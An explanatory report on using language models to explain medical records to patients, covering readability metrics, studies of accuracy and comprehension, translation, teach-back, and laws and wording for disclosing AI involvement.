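Over half of US adults read at or below a sixth-grade level, according to DHInsights' *EHR-Integrated interactive app helps patients understand their health records* (2025). Developers therefore often give a model a target grade and measure the result with a formula. The most common one is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which the US Navy commissioned in the 1970s for its training manuals:

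grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A grade of 8 means an American eighth-grader, aged 13 or 14, should be able to read the text. The last line of the nodule report, "Follow-up CT in 6 to 12 months recommended", has 8 words and 14 syllables if we count numbers and letters as spoken. Its grade is therefore 0.39 × 8 + 11.8 × 1.75 − 15.59, or 8.2. The table compares this line with three possible rewrites.

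| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up CT in 6 to 12 months recommended. | 8 | 14 | 8.2 |
| You should have a new scan in 6 to 12 months. | 11 | 11 | 0.5 |
| You may want a new scan in a year. | 9 | 9 | −0.3 |
| You do not need a new scan. | 7 | 7 | −1.1 |

The first rewrite keeps the meaning. The second weakens the advice and drops the earlier date, but has a lower grade level. The third is false and has the lowest grade level. The formula only measures length, so it also rates "lobe" and "stent" as easy words and "hospital" as a hard one.

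A reading grade can be a useful warning that a text is too difficult, but it makes a poor goal. In *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026), a system with a target of grade 6 or lower reduced the average grade of answers to 30 diabetes questions from 7.1 to 4.3, and only one answer missed the target. These grades don't measure whether the answers kept their meaning. *RephQA* (2025) tested 25 models on 533 health questions and tried several ways to make answers more readable. Training models with a reward for readability made the text much easier to read, but the answers were often less accurate.

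Simple words can also play down a serious finding. In one example from *Generative Pre-trained Transformer 4 makes cardiovascular magnetic resonance reports easy to understand*, GPT-4 wrote "it's a bit thick" about a dividing wall in a patient's heart that was up to 19 mm thick, when the upper limit of normal is about 12 mm. Radiology experts marked only 25 of 2,252 sentences (1.1%) as wrong or incomplete and 9 as potentially harmful. But most of their objections concerned misinterpreted terms, usually because the model had made a finding sound milder.

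Models can also give findings too little or too much emphasis. In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, four neuroradiologists judged 30 summaries and saw too little emphasis on findings in 18% of their ratings and too much in 12%. They found no invented findings, so a checker that only looks for made-up facts would probably have passed all 30 summaries.

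Asking the model to explain what the record means seems to work better than asking only for simpler words. A team at Duke University tried both on discharge summaries and came to prefer asking for meaning, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds March 28, 2025* (2025). The model was then more likely to define a concept and explain its implications.

### Definitions, originals and sources

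When an explanation keeps a medical term and defines it, the patient can look the term up and recognize it when she hears it again at the clinic. RadGPT, a tool from Stanford, picks out the important concepts in a scan report, explains each one and suggests questions with answers. Stanford HAI's *New Large Language Model Helps Patients Understand Their Radiology Reports* (2025) gives the example of a knee scan that showed "mild intrasubstance degeneration of the posterior horn of the medial meniscus". In plain words, the meniscus, a cushion in the knee, has gone a little flat, like a pillow, but can still function. The comparison is easy to understand, but "can still function" is inferred from "mild", and the patient might mistake it for the radiologist's own finding.

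The Stanford team had GPT-4 explain five concepts from each of 30 reports, 150 in total. Allegretto reports in *'RadGPT' may help patients understand radiology reports* that one radiologist and four radiologists in training rated the explanations 4.8 out of 5 on average. Only 5% averaged below 4. No patients took part, so the ratings are evidence that the explanations were medically sound, but they don't measure whether the explanations helped patients.

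Patients seem to like definitions. In *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Patients Reading Clinical Notes*, Mannhardt, Bondi-Kelly and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to simplify notes about breast cancer, define terms, answer common questions, extract key information and make a to-do list. All seven breast cancer patients they interviewed rated definitions as the most helpful addition. But the definitions had a higher Flesch-Kincaid grade than the notes, so a developer who relied on the grade alone would have removed the feature patients liked best.

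But the definitions contained more errors than any other feature. Clinicians found 82 errors across all five features and thought 28 could mislead a patient. The most common mistake was assuming too much context, such as defining "lower outer quadrant" as a part of the breast when the term can also apply to other parts of the body. Only one of the 82 errors came from the four notes that a clinician had written for the study. The other 81 came from eight real notes, which suggests that testing a tool on tidy, invented records makes it look safer than it is.

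A fixed glossary avoids some of these mistakes. Stanford and Duke used software that recognises terms in children's scan reports and attaches explanations that people wrote and checked in advance, so the same term always gets the same text. RT Medical's *Translating the report works* reports that 92.6% of the families who answered a survey said they understood the result better. RT Medical sells radiology software, and families who liked the feature were probably more likely to reply. A glossary can't explain how the findings fit together, so a hospital might use one for the terms and an LLM for the summary.

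**Showing the original.** A patient needs the original next to the simplified text to notice that a sentence is missing, because definitions only explain individual words. Mannhardt and colleagues built a tool that let readers switch between the two versions, and the patients they interviewed liked being able to check for accuracy. They didn't test this feature separately, so we don't know how many errors it helps people find. It would probably work well for the nodule report, where the woman only has to compare three lines. With a year of notes, she would need the software to take her to the right passage.

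Software can show patients the source of each statement, using the same links between claims and passages that automatic checkers use. *AI helps cancer patients better understand CT reports* (2025), from the Technical University of Munich, quotes a report that notes "a small pericardial effusion". The AI version tells the patient about a small amount of fluid around the heart and adds, "This is a common finding". The fluid is in the report, but the comment that it is common doesn't appear in the lines the university quotes, so that comment should carry a label such as "general information" and a medical reference. The difference matters to a cancer patient because fluid around the heart sometimes needs treatment.

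Some explanations go beyond the medical record because the developer instructed the model to add information. In *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Simplifications of Shoulder MRI Reports*, researchers told GPT-5 in February 2026 to cover which abnormal findings need treatment, what treatment doctors generally recommend and what the patient should avoid. Scan reports rarely include this information, so the model has to take most of it from elsewhere.

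A link can make a claim look well sourced even if the linked passage doesn't support it. For example, the claim "The spot hasn't grown" might link to "No prior imaging available for comparison". Software should therefore display the passage itself, so that patients can see the mismatch without clicking.

### Uncertainty, numbers and next steps

A good explanation conveys the same degree of certainty as the record. If the radiologist wrote that a shadow "may represent" an infection, the patient should read that it could be an infection. Even GPT-5-mini, the best model in the stress test with altered reports, often got this wrong.

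The explanation should also state what information the model didn't have. A summary of a cancer patient's care that leaves out her drugs is much less dangerous if it includes the sentence "I had no access to your medication list". For the woman with the nodule, the missing information is the scan from four years ago. "No prior imaging available for comparison" is of little use to her as a statement about the radiologist's files, but it becomes useful when rephrased as "Have you ever had a chest scan anywhere else?"

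Words such as "common" and "rare" mean different things to different people. In EU medicine leaflets, a "common" side effect affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 users, and many readers would probably guess more. A percentage is more exact, but "a 1% risk" doesn't specify 1% of what. "Of 100 people with a spot like yours, about 1 has cancer and 99 don't" specifies the group and states both outcomes. A hospital should use the same group size throughout, because some readers will take 1 in 100 for a higher risk than 1 in 25. It should take the figures from a guideline that fits the patient, because a figure that a model generates without a source may apply to a different group.

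The patient then has to know what to do. If she is told only to "follow up with your doctor", she may not know who will book the scan, when she should hear about it or whom to call if she doesn't. Most of these details are not in the report, so the hospital has to add them from its scheduling system or a standard text. A model that writes a to-do list from the notes alone may make mistakes. One patient in the interviews found a drug on her list that she no longer took.

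Suggested questions can help where the record has no answer. The woman could ask her doctor, "Can you get my old scan?" or "Could the spot have anything to do with my cough?" RadGPT's raters gave questions tailored to the whole report an average of 3 out of 3, and preferred questions written by the LLM to ones from a fixed template. Patients don't have to trust the model much to use these questions, because a clinician will answer them and a poor one would take up only a minute of the appointment.

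### Two explanations of the same report

A poor explanation of the nodule report might read:

> The news is good. Your scan shows only a tiny mark on your lung, and it has not changed. You may want another scan in a year. Your doctor can answer any questions you have.

A better explanation is longer. It assumes that the hospital's chosen guideline puts the cancer risk at about 1 in 100 for spots of this size.

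> Your scan shows a small round spot, called a nodule, in the upper part of your right lung. It is 6 mm across, slightly smaller than a pea. From this report alone, nobody can tell whether it is cancer. About 99 of every 100 people with a spot like this do not have cancer, and 1 does. Your own risk depends partly on your age and on whether you have smoked. The radiologist recommends another CT scan in 6 to 12 months to see whether the spot has grown. Please do not skip it, even if you feel well. The report does not show that anyone has booked this scan. If you have not heard from your doctor within two weeks, call the clinic at the number below. The radiologist had no older scan for comparison. If you have ever had a chest scan, at any hospital, tell your doctor. The AI that wrote this text could read only this CT report, not your other records.

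| Poor version | Better version | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| "Good news!" | "nobody can tell whether it is cancer", followed by the risk | The report supports neither good nor bad news, and a cheerful opening may stop her reading |
| "only a tiny mark on your lung" | Keeps "nodule", the size, the side and the part of the lung | She can check each detail against the first line of the report |
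| "It has not changed" | "no older scan to compare with this one" | The poor version invents a comparison, while the better one prompts her to mention her old scan |
| "You may want a new scan in a year" | "recommends another CT scan in 6 to 12 months" | Restores the recommendation and the earlier date |
| "Ask your doctor if you have questions" | Says that the scan may not be booked, and when to call | She has a reason to act if nobody contacts her |
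| Nothing about what the model read | "only this CT report" | She knows that her other records played no part |

The poor text might lead the woman to miss her scan, but it has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 0.2, which by the formula means a first grader could read it. The better text has a grade of about 6.

The better version is about 170 words, several times as long as the report, and someone who wants only the main point may give up before the part about older scans. The hospital could put the next step first and let the patient open the rest. The two statements about risk come from outside the report, so the software should cite the guideline as their source.

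### Feeling informed and being informed

Patients usually say they understand AI explanations much better than the originals, as Alabed and colleagues found when they pooled ratings from studies of scan reports. A more recent trial, *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification* by Horr, Walther and colleagues (2026), had the same result. In a hospital waiting area in Germany, 100 adults read either a brain scan report or a version that GPT-4o had simplified and two radiologists had reviewed. The simplified version scored 4.0 out of 5 for clarity and structure, compared with 2.2 for the original. The researchers state that they did not test comprehension.

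The largest trial with patients who read about their own scans has the same gap. For *A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification* (2025), Prucker and colleagues recruited 200 people with cancer who had a routine CT scan in Munich in April and May 2025. They alternately assigned patients to receive the standard report or a version simplified by Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024. A radiologist had to review each simplified report before the patient received it. All patients knew which report they had received.

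The median reading time fell from 7 minutes to 2, and the Flesch-Kincaid grade fell from 13.7 to 8.9. Of the patients given simplified reports, 80% said the text was easy to understand, compared with 9% in the other group, but they were rating their own understanding. The shorter reading time is also hard to interpret, because people read a text faster when it leaves something out.

The radiologists found factual errors in 6% of the simplified reports and omissions in 7%. They judged 4% severely wrong and 4% severely incomplete. These rates are far higher than the pooled 0.9% for clinically significant errors, although the studies may have defined severity differently. Patients received corrected versions, so the trial shows how they liked reviewed explanations, not unreviewed ones.

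RT Medical has also described a study at Emory University in which 100 patients used GPT-5 summaries with clickable terms and short videos. Their median rating of their own comprehension rose from 4 to 5 out of 5. Radiologists edited the summaries first, removing about 25 words and adding 0.13 on average. They may have added so little because GPT-5 rarely left anything out, or because omissions are hard to spot and they missed some.

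In *A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT4-Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the Duke team tested what patients understood from discharge summaries. Between December 2023 and February 2024, 553 patients each read four summaries, two in the original and two in GPT-4's plain-language version. The summaries covered heart failure, pneumonia, stroke and a complication of diabetes. After each one, patients answered four multiple-choice questions, for example about why the person was in hospital and which drugs to take afterwards.

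| Measure | Original | GPT-4 version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 4 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Self-rated comprehension, out of 16 | 12.6 | 14.9 |
| Reading time | 324 seconds | 158 seconds |

Patients who reported less health knowledge gained more from the GPT-4 versions, as did Black and Hispanic patients. In a preliminary analysis that accounted for other aspects of health literacy, Black patients scored 0.63 points lower than white patients on the originals and 0.22 points lower on the GPT-4 versions. This is encouraging because the usual paperwork serves these groups badly.

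But it may not hold for everyone in those groups. Of the 1,039 people who enrolled, only 553 finished, and those who dropped out were disproportionately Black and without a bachelor's degree, according to 2 Minute Medicine. Kumar and colleagues recruited through the patient portal, so every participant already had an account. The participants also read about other people's illnesses, and someone who has just had a stroke may take in less.

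The self-ratings were a poor guide to the test scores. With the originals, patients rated their comprehension 12.6 out of 16 but answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Mannhardt and colleagues found a different mismatch in June 2023, when 200 people, nearly all women over 40, read three notes each. With all of GPT-4's additions, self-rated comprehension rose from 1.45 to 2.25 on a scale up to 3, but the share of correct answers about what the patient should do next rose only from 54% to 61%. A hospital that relied on satisfaction surveys would have underestimated the benefit in one study and overestimated it in the other.

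*Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* found that even medical and nursing students did better with an AI letter. The study included 791 students in Turin and 341 other adults. The students' median score was 4 with GPT-4's letter and 3 with the conventional one, while the other adults scored 4 and 2. The researchers assigned the letters by whether a person's age was odd or even, which isn't truly random but seems unlikely to explain these differences.

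Multiple-choice questions may overstate how well a reader understands, since she only has to recognise the right answer. For *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension* (2026), Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues instead asked 48 actors who play patients in medical training to write down a letter's important points in their own words while they could still see it. Each actor read a German discharge letter and GPT-4's version of it, in random order. With the original, they fully stated 38.5% of the key points and left out 34.8%. With GPT-4's version, they fully stated 45.7% and left out 24.3%.

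The gain was largest for medication, where the share of fully stated points rose from 51% to 67%. For follow-up tasks it rose from 39% to 49%, so the actors still did not fully state about half of these. The actors improved little on lifestyle advice or on how to prevent complications, which often requires a reader to connect a symptom with an action. Holderried and colleagues excluded five of the original 72 points because GPT-4 had left them out of its letters, but including them did not change the overall pattern.

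All four of these tests used GPT-4, and newer models may write better explanations. The Emory study used GPT-5 but can't show that they do, because it relied on self-ratings. Better understanding also may not be enough to change what patients can do. At a German hospital, AI-written discharge summaries made patients feel more able to manage their own health but did not significantly improve their health literacy, according to HealthManagement's *LLM discharge summaries improve patient activation*.

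### Explanations in another language

Patients who don't read English well may benefit most from AI explanations, but they are also less able to check them. Mass General Brigham's *Using AI to Simplify Neuroradiology Reports Without Losing Accuracy* describes a study from May 2026 in which GPT-4o simplified 500 reports of brain and spine scans to a middle-school level and translated some of them into Spanish. Two neuroradiologists looked for errors in the simplified reports, and certified medical interpreters rated translations without knowing whether GPT-4o or human experts had produced them. The ratings did not differ significantly between the two. A study with few translations can miss a real difference, so this result doesn't prove that they were equally good.

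Results for other languages are also promising. OpenAI's o1 model simplified 30 emergency scan reports and translated them into Spanish, Arabic and Mandarin, according to AuntMinnie's *LLM could help translate radiology reports for patients*. Nine interpreters, three for each language, rated its translations 4 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3 for Google Translate. But interpreters understand both languages and usually the medicine, so their ratings can't show how much a patient would understand.

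*Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, a randomised study, suggests that even a perfect translation might not be enough for patients to understand medical information. In the study, 121 people with limited English read a booklet about myeloma, a blood cancer, in either a machine or a professional translation. Two questions tested whether they understood the aim of treatment, including that the medicines can't cure the disease completely. Only 10 of the 61 people who read the machine translation and 9 of the 60 who read the professional one got both right. The results were similar apparently because the booklet itself was too difficult.

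A hospital can at least check the details that a translation must not change. *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic* lists these as the BI-RADS category (how suspicious a finding is), the recommendation, the measurements and the side of the breast. Software can compare most of these across languages. A person has to check tone and certainty, and the patient's own doctor may not know the language. The hospital could have an interpreter read a sample of the translations, and could show the patient a direct translation of the original report next to the simplified text so that she can compare them.

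LLMonFHIR, an app from Stanford, can read its answers aloud for people who can't read well in any language. It can also switch languages and adjust the amount of detail. DHInsights reported that five physicians rated its answers highly in a pilot with invented records, but that its explanations of laboratory results were uneven and sometimes left out key details. Listeners can't easily go back to a sentence or compare it with the original record, so a spoken explanation should be short and repeat the next step.

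### Asking the patient to explain it back

Clinicians use a simple method called teach-back to find out whether a patient has understood. A nurse might say, "I want to be sure I explained this well. Can you tell me what happens next with your lung?" If the patient answers that she has to come back only if the cough gets worse, the nurse explains the second scan again in different words and asks once more. The nurse presents the question as a check on her own explanation so that the patient doesn't feel tested.

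Holderried and colleagues tested something close to the first half of teach-back, since participants had to restate the letter in their own words. Two clinicians marked the answers afterwards, but nobody corrected misunderstandings while participants were still reading. The researchers suggest teach-back as one possible addition to AI letters and say it still needs a prospective trial.

An AI version would be easy to build. After the explanation, a portal assistant could ask the woman when her next scan is due and what it is for, compare her answer with the record and explain again what she missed. The correct answers should come from the source record or a clinician. If the model left out the second scan and then checked her answer against its own explanation, it would mark her answer correct when she left out the scan too.

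A trial would need to test understanding some days later, because patients can repeat a sentence they have just read without knowing what it means. It should also count how many people close the window when a chatbot starts asking questions. If the woman twice gives a wrong answer about the second scan, the assistant should stop explaining and send her answer to a nurse, who can call her on Monday.

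## Telling patients that AI was involved

If the woman receives the explanation of her nodule report through the portal under her doctor's name, she will probably assume that her doctor wrote it. She may then read it less critically than she would if she knew it came from a machine. Disclosure means telling her that AI wrote or helped write the text, and whether a clinician checked it.

Patients are poor at recognising when AI wrote what they are reading. Zhou, Hoda and Ling (2026), in *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health*, showed 275 Australians two short summaries of the same invented consultation, one by GPT-4 and one by a general practitioner. Only 53.8% identified the AI summary, about what guessing would produce, although 70.9% preferred it. Many judged by style, such as whether a text seemed to follow a template. The study used only one pair of texts, but Shulman, Kitkowska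 and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, also found little evidence that people could tell AI advice about diabetes and back pain from human advice. Neither experience of the condition nor training in recognising AI text helped. Shulman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people did somewhat better, identifying about 65% of chatbot and human answers correctly.

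### What a notice can contain

The shortest notice is a bare label, such as "AI generated this message". It is true and quick to read, but the woman can't do much with it. She learns that there could be a mistake somewhere, with no hint of where to look or whom to ask. A full notice for an explanation that went out automatically on Friday evening might read:

> AI wrote this explanation. No doctor or nurse has checked it. The AI read only your CT report, so the explanation does not take into account why you had the scan or any other scans you may have had. It cannot tell you whether the spot is cancer. Your doctor, Dr. Lee, has not opened the report yet. You can call the number below, day or night, to speak to a nurse.

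| Part of the notice | What the woman can do with it |
|---|---|
| AI wrote the text | Compare it with the report before she relies on it |
| The AI read only the CT report | Tell her doctor about her older scan |
| No clinician has checked it | Understand that nobody at the hospital may have seen her result yet |
| It cannot tell whether the spot is cancer | Avoid reading a calm tone as an all-clear |
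| How to reach a nurse | Ask on Friday instead of worrying until Monday |

The bare label gives the woman only the information in the first row. If Dr. Lee reviews the text on Monday and compares it with the CT report, the second sentence should change to "Dr. Lee has compared it with your CT report". A name is more useful than "a clinician" because it tells the woman whom she can ask about the text.

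People skip long notices, and the full notice is about 70 words, more than twice as long as the CT report. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) cites the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who argues that mere disclosure will mean little to patients while technical details may overwhelm them. The notice leaves out technical details such as the model's name or the size of its training data, because they wouldn't help the woman decide what to do. A hospital could show the first two sentences and the phone number at the top, and put the other limits next to the statements they affect.

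*Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* showed patients prototype labels for medical AI, and some appreciated the screen on limitations because it prompted them to take questions to their clinicians. One participant in the focus groups for *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* wanted to know about AI in portal messages before seeing the doctor, to have time to think about it. A hospital can explain its use of AI when a patient signs up for the portal, but she may have forgotten by the time her scan result arrives, so each message needs a notice too.

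A notice that AI was involved can get lost when a patient shares the explanation. If she copies the text into an email to her daughter, a banner at the top of the portal page won't be included. A sentence in the explanation itself is more likely to be kept, although Shulman and colleagues point out that people can easily remove a warning that a chatbot includes in its answer.

### What people in Geneva asked for

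*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) describes six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals on what patients should be told about AI, which experts usually decide. The panel included health professionals, software developers, administrators, medical students, four patients, a carer and a parent. The first workshop started with open questions and no technical introduction. In the second, participants sorted possible transparency measures into essential, useful and accessory.

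| Measure | Participants who called it essential |
|---|---|
| A person reviews an automated decision on request | 84% |
| The system states how confident it is | 68% |
| It explains the factors behind its output | 68% |
| People know when AI is in use | 60% |
| They can contact a person | 56% |
| They know what role humans play | 48% |
| They get concrete examples and limits | 32% |
| They learn how the model works in general | 24% |

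The top item is a right to ask for review, which differs from having a clinician read every text in advance. The full notice above doesn't explicitly offer this right, but the hospital could add it in one sentence: "You can ask for a doctor to check this explanation." Checking on request would be much less work than reviewing every text, but it only helps patients who suspect that something is wrong.

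Participants later rated how much transparency they would need before accepting AI in five situations. The average rose from 6.5 out of 10 for a chatbot that informs the public to 7.7 for a tool that recommends treatment. For the chatbot, participants rated the need to know that AI was in use at 7.7, near the top of the list. A 20-minute briefing on how researchers try to explain AI models hardly changed the ratings, which suggests that misunderstanding the technology was not the only reason people wanted disclosure.

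Only 20 to 29 people attended each session, and just six of the original 31 members represented patients, carers or parents. All were volunteers, and their individual ratings varied widely. Bjelogrlic and colleagues therefore present the workshop method as their main result. A hospital that wants to know what its own patients expect could repeat the workshops with more patients.

### How a label changes what readers think

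People tend to rate a text lower when they believe that AI was involved. Cavalier and colleagues measured this in late 2023 with 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system. The participants read invented exchanges with a doctor about a prescription refill, nausea from an antibiotic, and a lung scan that had found a mass, probably a benign growth. Each question had two replies, one written by doctors and one written by GPT-3.5 that doctors had checked and barely changed.

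The researchers then varied the label. They credited one version of the message entirely to Dr. T, described another as created with help from text generation software and checked by Dr. T for accuracy, and left a third unlabeled. They assigned labels regardless of who had actually written the reply, to separate the effect of the label from that of the text. The table gives the average change on a scale from 1 to 5, as reported in the supplement by Cavalier and colleagues.

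| Comparison | Satisfaction | Usefulness | Feeling cared for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI text instead of a doctor's text | +0.30 | +0.28 | +0.43 |
| AI label instead of no label | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.16 |
| AI label instead of a doctor label | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.19 |

The AI label lowered satisfaction by less than the AI text raised it. The label's effect didn't differ significantly between AI texts and doctors' texts, so we can roughly add the two effects. An AI reply labeled as AI would then score about 0.2 points higher for satisfaction than a doctor's reply without a label. With the AI label, 78% of ratings were positive, compared with 81% without a label. The label didn't lower ratings significantly more when the subject was the lung scan than when it was the refill.

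The gain from AI-written text may be smaller elsewhere. The doctors' reply about the refill was one short sentence, while GPT-3.5 wrote a paragraph with an apology and thanks. If a hospital's clinicians already send thorough explanations, AI may add little, and the label would still have a drawback. The participants were also volunteers with a median age of 57, and 80% of those who gave their education had a degree.

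Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, ran two experiments in which everyone read the same medical advice. They randomly told participants that it came from a doctor, an AI chatbot, or an AI chatbot whose answers a doctor had revised. ChatGPT 3.5 had actually drafted all of the advice, and a physician had edited it. The first experiment included 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities, and the second included 1,230 people representative of the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity.

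Participants found the advice less reliable and less empathetic if they thought AI was involved, but just as easy to understand. In the first experiment, reliability ratings were 0.28 standard deviations lower with the AI label than with the doctor label. If we picked one reader from each group at random, the one who saw the doctor label would give the higher rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. In the second experiment, people were also less willing to follow advice with an AI label.

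In the first experiment, telling readers that a doctor had revised the chatbot's advice didn't make them rate it as more reliable or empathetic. This seems to contradict the survey by Zhou and colleagues, in which 88% of Australians said they would be more comfortable if their doctor reviewed AI summaries first. But the survey asked people to imagine the same summary with and without a review, which makes review look attractive. Participants in the experiments saw only one label each, as a patient would, and may have reacted mainly to the word "AI". Review may also matter more when the reviewer is the patient's own doctor instead of an unnamed one on a website.

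More recent data suggest that people still prefer human advice. In July 2025, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, 2026) randomly told 1,502 US adults that advice came from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Participants rated advice attributed to the human nurse as more credible. But those who were sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent, and the human nurse as less competent, than other participants did, so an AI label may not lower their trust.

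Whether the advice sounded right mattered about as much as who gave it, and sometimes more. Accurate advice that went against common sense seemed less credible, especially in a high-risk situation. If the woman with the nodule fears cancer, "wait at least six months for another scan" may sound wrong to her whoever wrote it, so the explanation has to give the reason for the wait.

These experiments may exaggerate the effect of a label in a real portal, because they excluded people who hadn't taken it in. Landrum and colleagues removed anyone who couldn't name the source of the advice. Reis and colleagues excluded 137 of the 1,367 people (10%) who finished their second experiment, for the same reason. Patients anxious about a scan result may be even more likely to overlook a label in small print.

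### Choosing the words

Cavalier and colleagues also asked 893 of their participants to rank five wordings by how comfortable they felt with Dr. T's use of automated tools. The table shortens some of the wordings.

| Wording | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|
| Written by Dr. T with the support of automated tools | 33% | 18% |
| Created with text generation software and checked for accuracy by Dr. T | 25% | 27% |
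| Reviewed and edited by Dr. T using automated tools to improve care | 18% | 8% |
| Drafted with automated tools, then reviewed and edited by Dr. T | 15% | 12% |
| Reviewed and edited by Dr. T using artificial intelligence to care for patients more effectively | 9% | 35% |

The most popular wording, which Duke's health system planned to use, is also the vaguest. "Automated tools" could mean a spell checker, and "written by Dr. T" is false if AI wrote the message and she only approved it. The only version that mentioned artificial intelligence was the least popular, but it also sounded like an advertisement, so either the mention of AI or the promotional tone could have put people off.

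A hospital that chooses its notice by how comfortable patients feel will tend to pick one that tells them less. It would do better to write several accurate notices and test which ones patients understand. It could ask patients who wrote the text, whether anyone had checked it and what the AI hadn't read. A notice such as "AI drafted this message and Dr. T checked it against your report" is about as short as the popular one and hard to misunderstand.

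### If patients find out later

In the ratings, AI labels make people a little less satisfied with good texts and less willing to follow good advice, so a hospital might decide not to tell patients that AI was involved. If the woman with the nodule doubted a correct explanation, she could skip the second scan. But a bare label would also protect her by making her doubt an explanation that wrongly called the nodule "a tiny mark". A notice that lists what the AI didn't read is more useful because it directs her doubt to the likely gaps.

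Not telling patients that AI was involved can also damage trust if they find out later. *Generative AI as Third Agent* mentions a patient who was disappointed to learn that she had been corresponding with a chatbot. It also cites a non-medical study in which people found a conversation partner less cooperative if they thought the partner was using AI-generated replies. In the Australian survey, 42.2% of participants expected to trust a summary less if they suspected that AI had written it, while 24.7% disagreed. None of these findings shows how much trust patients lose when they learn that AI wrote their doctor's messages and nobody had told them. Researchers could test this by having participants read several messages, revealing who wrote them, and then measuring trust in the next message.

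Until someone has done this, satisfaction scores can't settle the matter. Suppose that disclosure lowers every patient's satisfaction by 0.09 points per message, as at Duke, and that one in ten patients would find out if they weren't told. Satisfaction among those who found out would have to fall by more than 0.9 points per message for silence to do more harm on average. That is a large drop on a five-point scale, so a hospital that looked only at satisfaction might decide not to disclose. It would probably underestimate the harm, since a patient who felt deceived might also distrust messages that her doctor did write.

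The better argument for disclosure is that patients can use the information. Cavalier and colleagues also argue that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from, and that hiding the source would widen the imbalance of power between patients and clinicians. They say that letting each patient choose whether to be told about AI is ethically reasonable but hard in practice. *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?* adds that disclosure should be "policy, not etiquette", so it shouldn't depend on which clinician answers a message.

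### What the law requires

California has one of the most specific disclosure laws, *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024). It applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce messages to patients about their health. They must tell the patient that generative AI produced the message and explain how to contact a person. The notice must appear at the beginning of a letter or email, throughout a chat, and at the start and end of an audio message. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

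The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the National Law Review, and an August 2026 paper by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences still lists it as existing law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Analysis of New Requirements for Generative AI Use by Healthcare Entities* notes that the law may also create indirect obligations for developers. In practice, a hospital needs its software supplier to build the notice into the chat window.

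Of the three ways an explanation can reach the woman, AB 3030 clearly requires a notice only for the portal assistant. A draft that a clinician reviews is exempt. A consumer chatbot such as ChatGPT generally falls outside the law because its maker isn't a clinic or a hospital. Its users know they are talking to AI, but the law doesn't entitle them to the other information a good notice would include, such as how to reach a person. Even for the portal assistant, the law doesn't specify when that person has to be available, so a hospital could comply on Friday evening with a phone number that nobody answers until Monday.

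Other laws fill some of these gaps. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids AI products from implying that a licensed human professional is giving the advice. A chatbot that called itself "Nurse Dobson" would probably break this law, but it's less clear whether one that called itself an "AI nurse" would. The ban applies to developers as well as clinics. It doesn't require ordinary AI explanations to carry a notice that AI was involved.

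| Law | What patients must be told | If a clinician reviewed the AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030, since January 2025 | That generative AI produced the message, and how to contact a person | No notice needed |
| Texas SB 1188, since September 2025 | That a practitioner uses AI for diagnosis, including recommendations based on the patient's record | Notice still needed, and the practitioner must review what the AI produces |
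| Texas HB 149, since January 2026 | That they are interacting with AI, if a provider uses it in their care | No explicit exemption |
| Utah's AI disclosure law, as amended in 2025 | That they are interacting with generative AI, if a licensed professional uses it for high-risk matters such as medical advice | Probably no notice, as the patient deals with the clinician |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act, from 2 August 2026 | That they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious | Probably no notice, for the same reason |

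SB 1188 may not cover an explanation of the nodule report, because putting a radiologist's finding into plain words isn't clearly diagnosis. HB 149 is broader, but it sets only a deadline for disclosure, normally the day the treatment or service begins. A Texas hospital could therefore put a general statement in its new-patient forms, and patients might not get their first AI explanation until years later. California's rule is more useful to a patient here because the notice comes with the message. Utah's legislature has extended its law only until July 2027.

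The EU rule works well for chatbots but poorly for letters. A company that offers a portal assistant in France has to make sure users know that the assistant is AI. But if a French doctor sends a letter that AI drafted, the patient is dealing with the doctor, not with the AI. Article 50 separately requires a label on AI text about matters of public interest, but only if the text is published, so a private letter isn't covered. This requirement also exempts text that a person has reviewed and takes editorial responsibility for, much like California's exemption.

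### California's exemption for reviewed messages

AB 3030 requires no notice if the message has been "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider". A reasonable argument for this exemption is that doctors have long sent standard paragraphs and letters that colleagues drafted, usually without mentioning it, and that a doctor who reads and sends a text takes responsibility for it. The exemption also gives hospitals a reason to have a provider read the drafts.

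But the law doesn't define a review. It sets no minimum time and doesn't require the reviewer to open the source record, know the patient or change anything. A doctor who glances at a draft for five seconds could claim the same exemption as one who checks every line against the CT report. If the physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues had been handling real messages in California, the errors they missed would have reached patients without any sign that AI was involved.

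The law's incentive to review is also weaker than it looks. Reviewing every explanation means paying for clinicians' time, while a label costs almost nothing. The law therefore gives a hospital little reason to review unless it wants to avoid labels, and in that case the hospital gains the most by reviewing as fast as possible.

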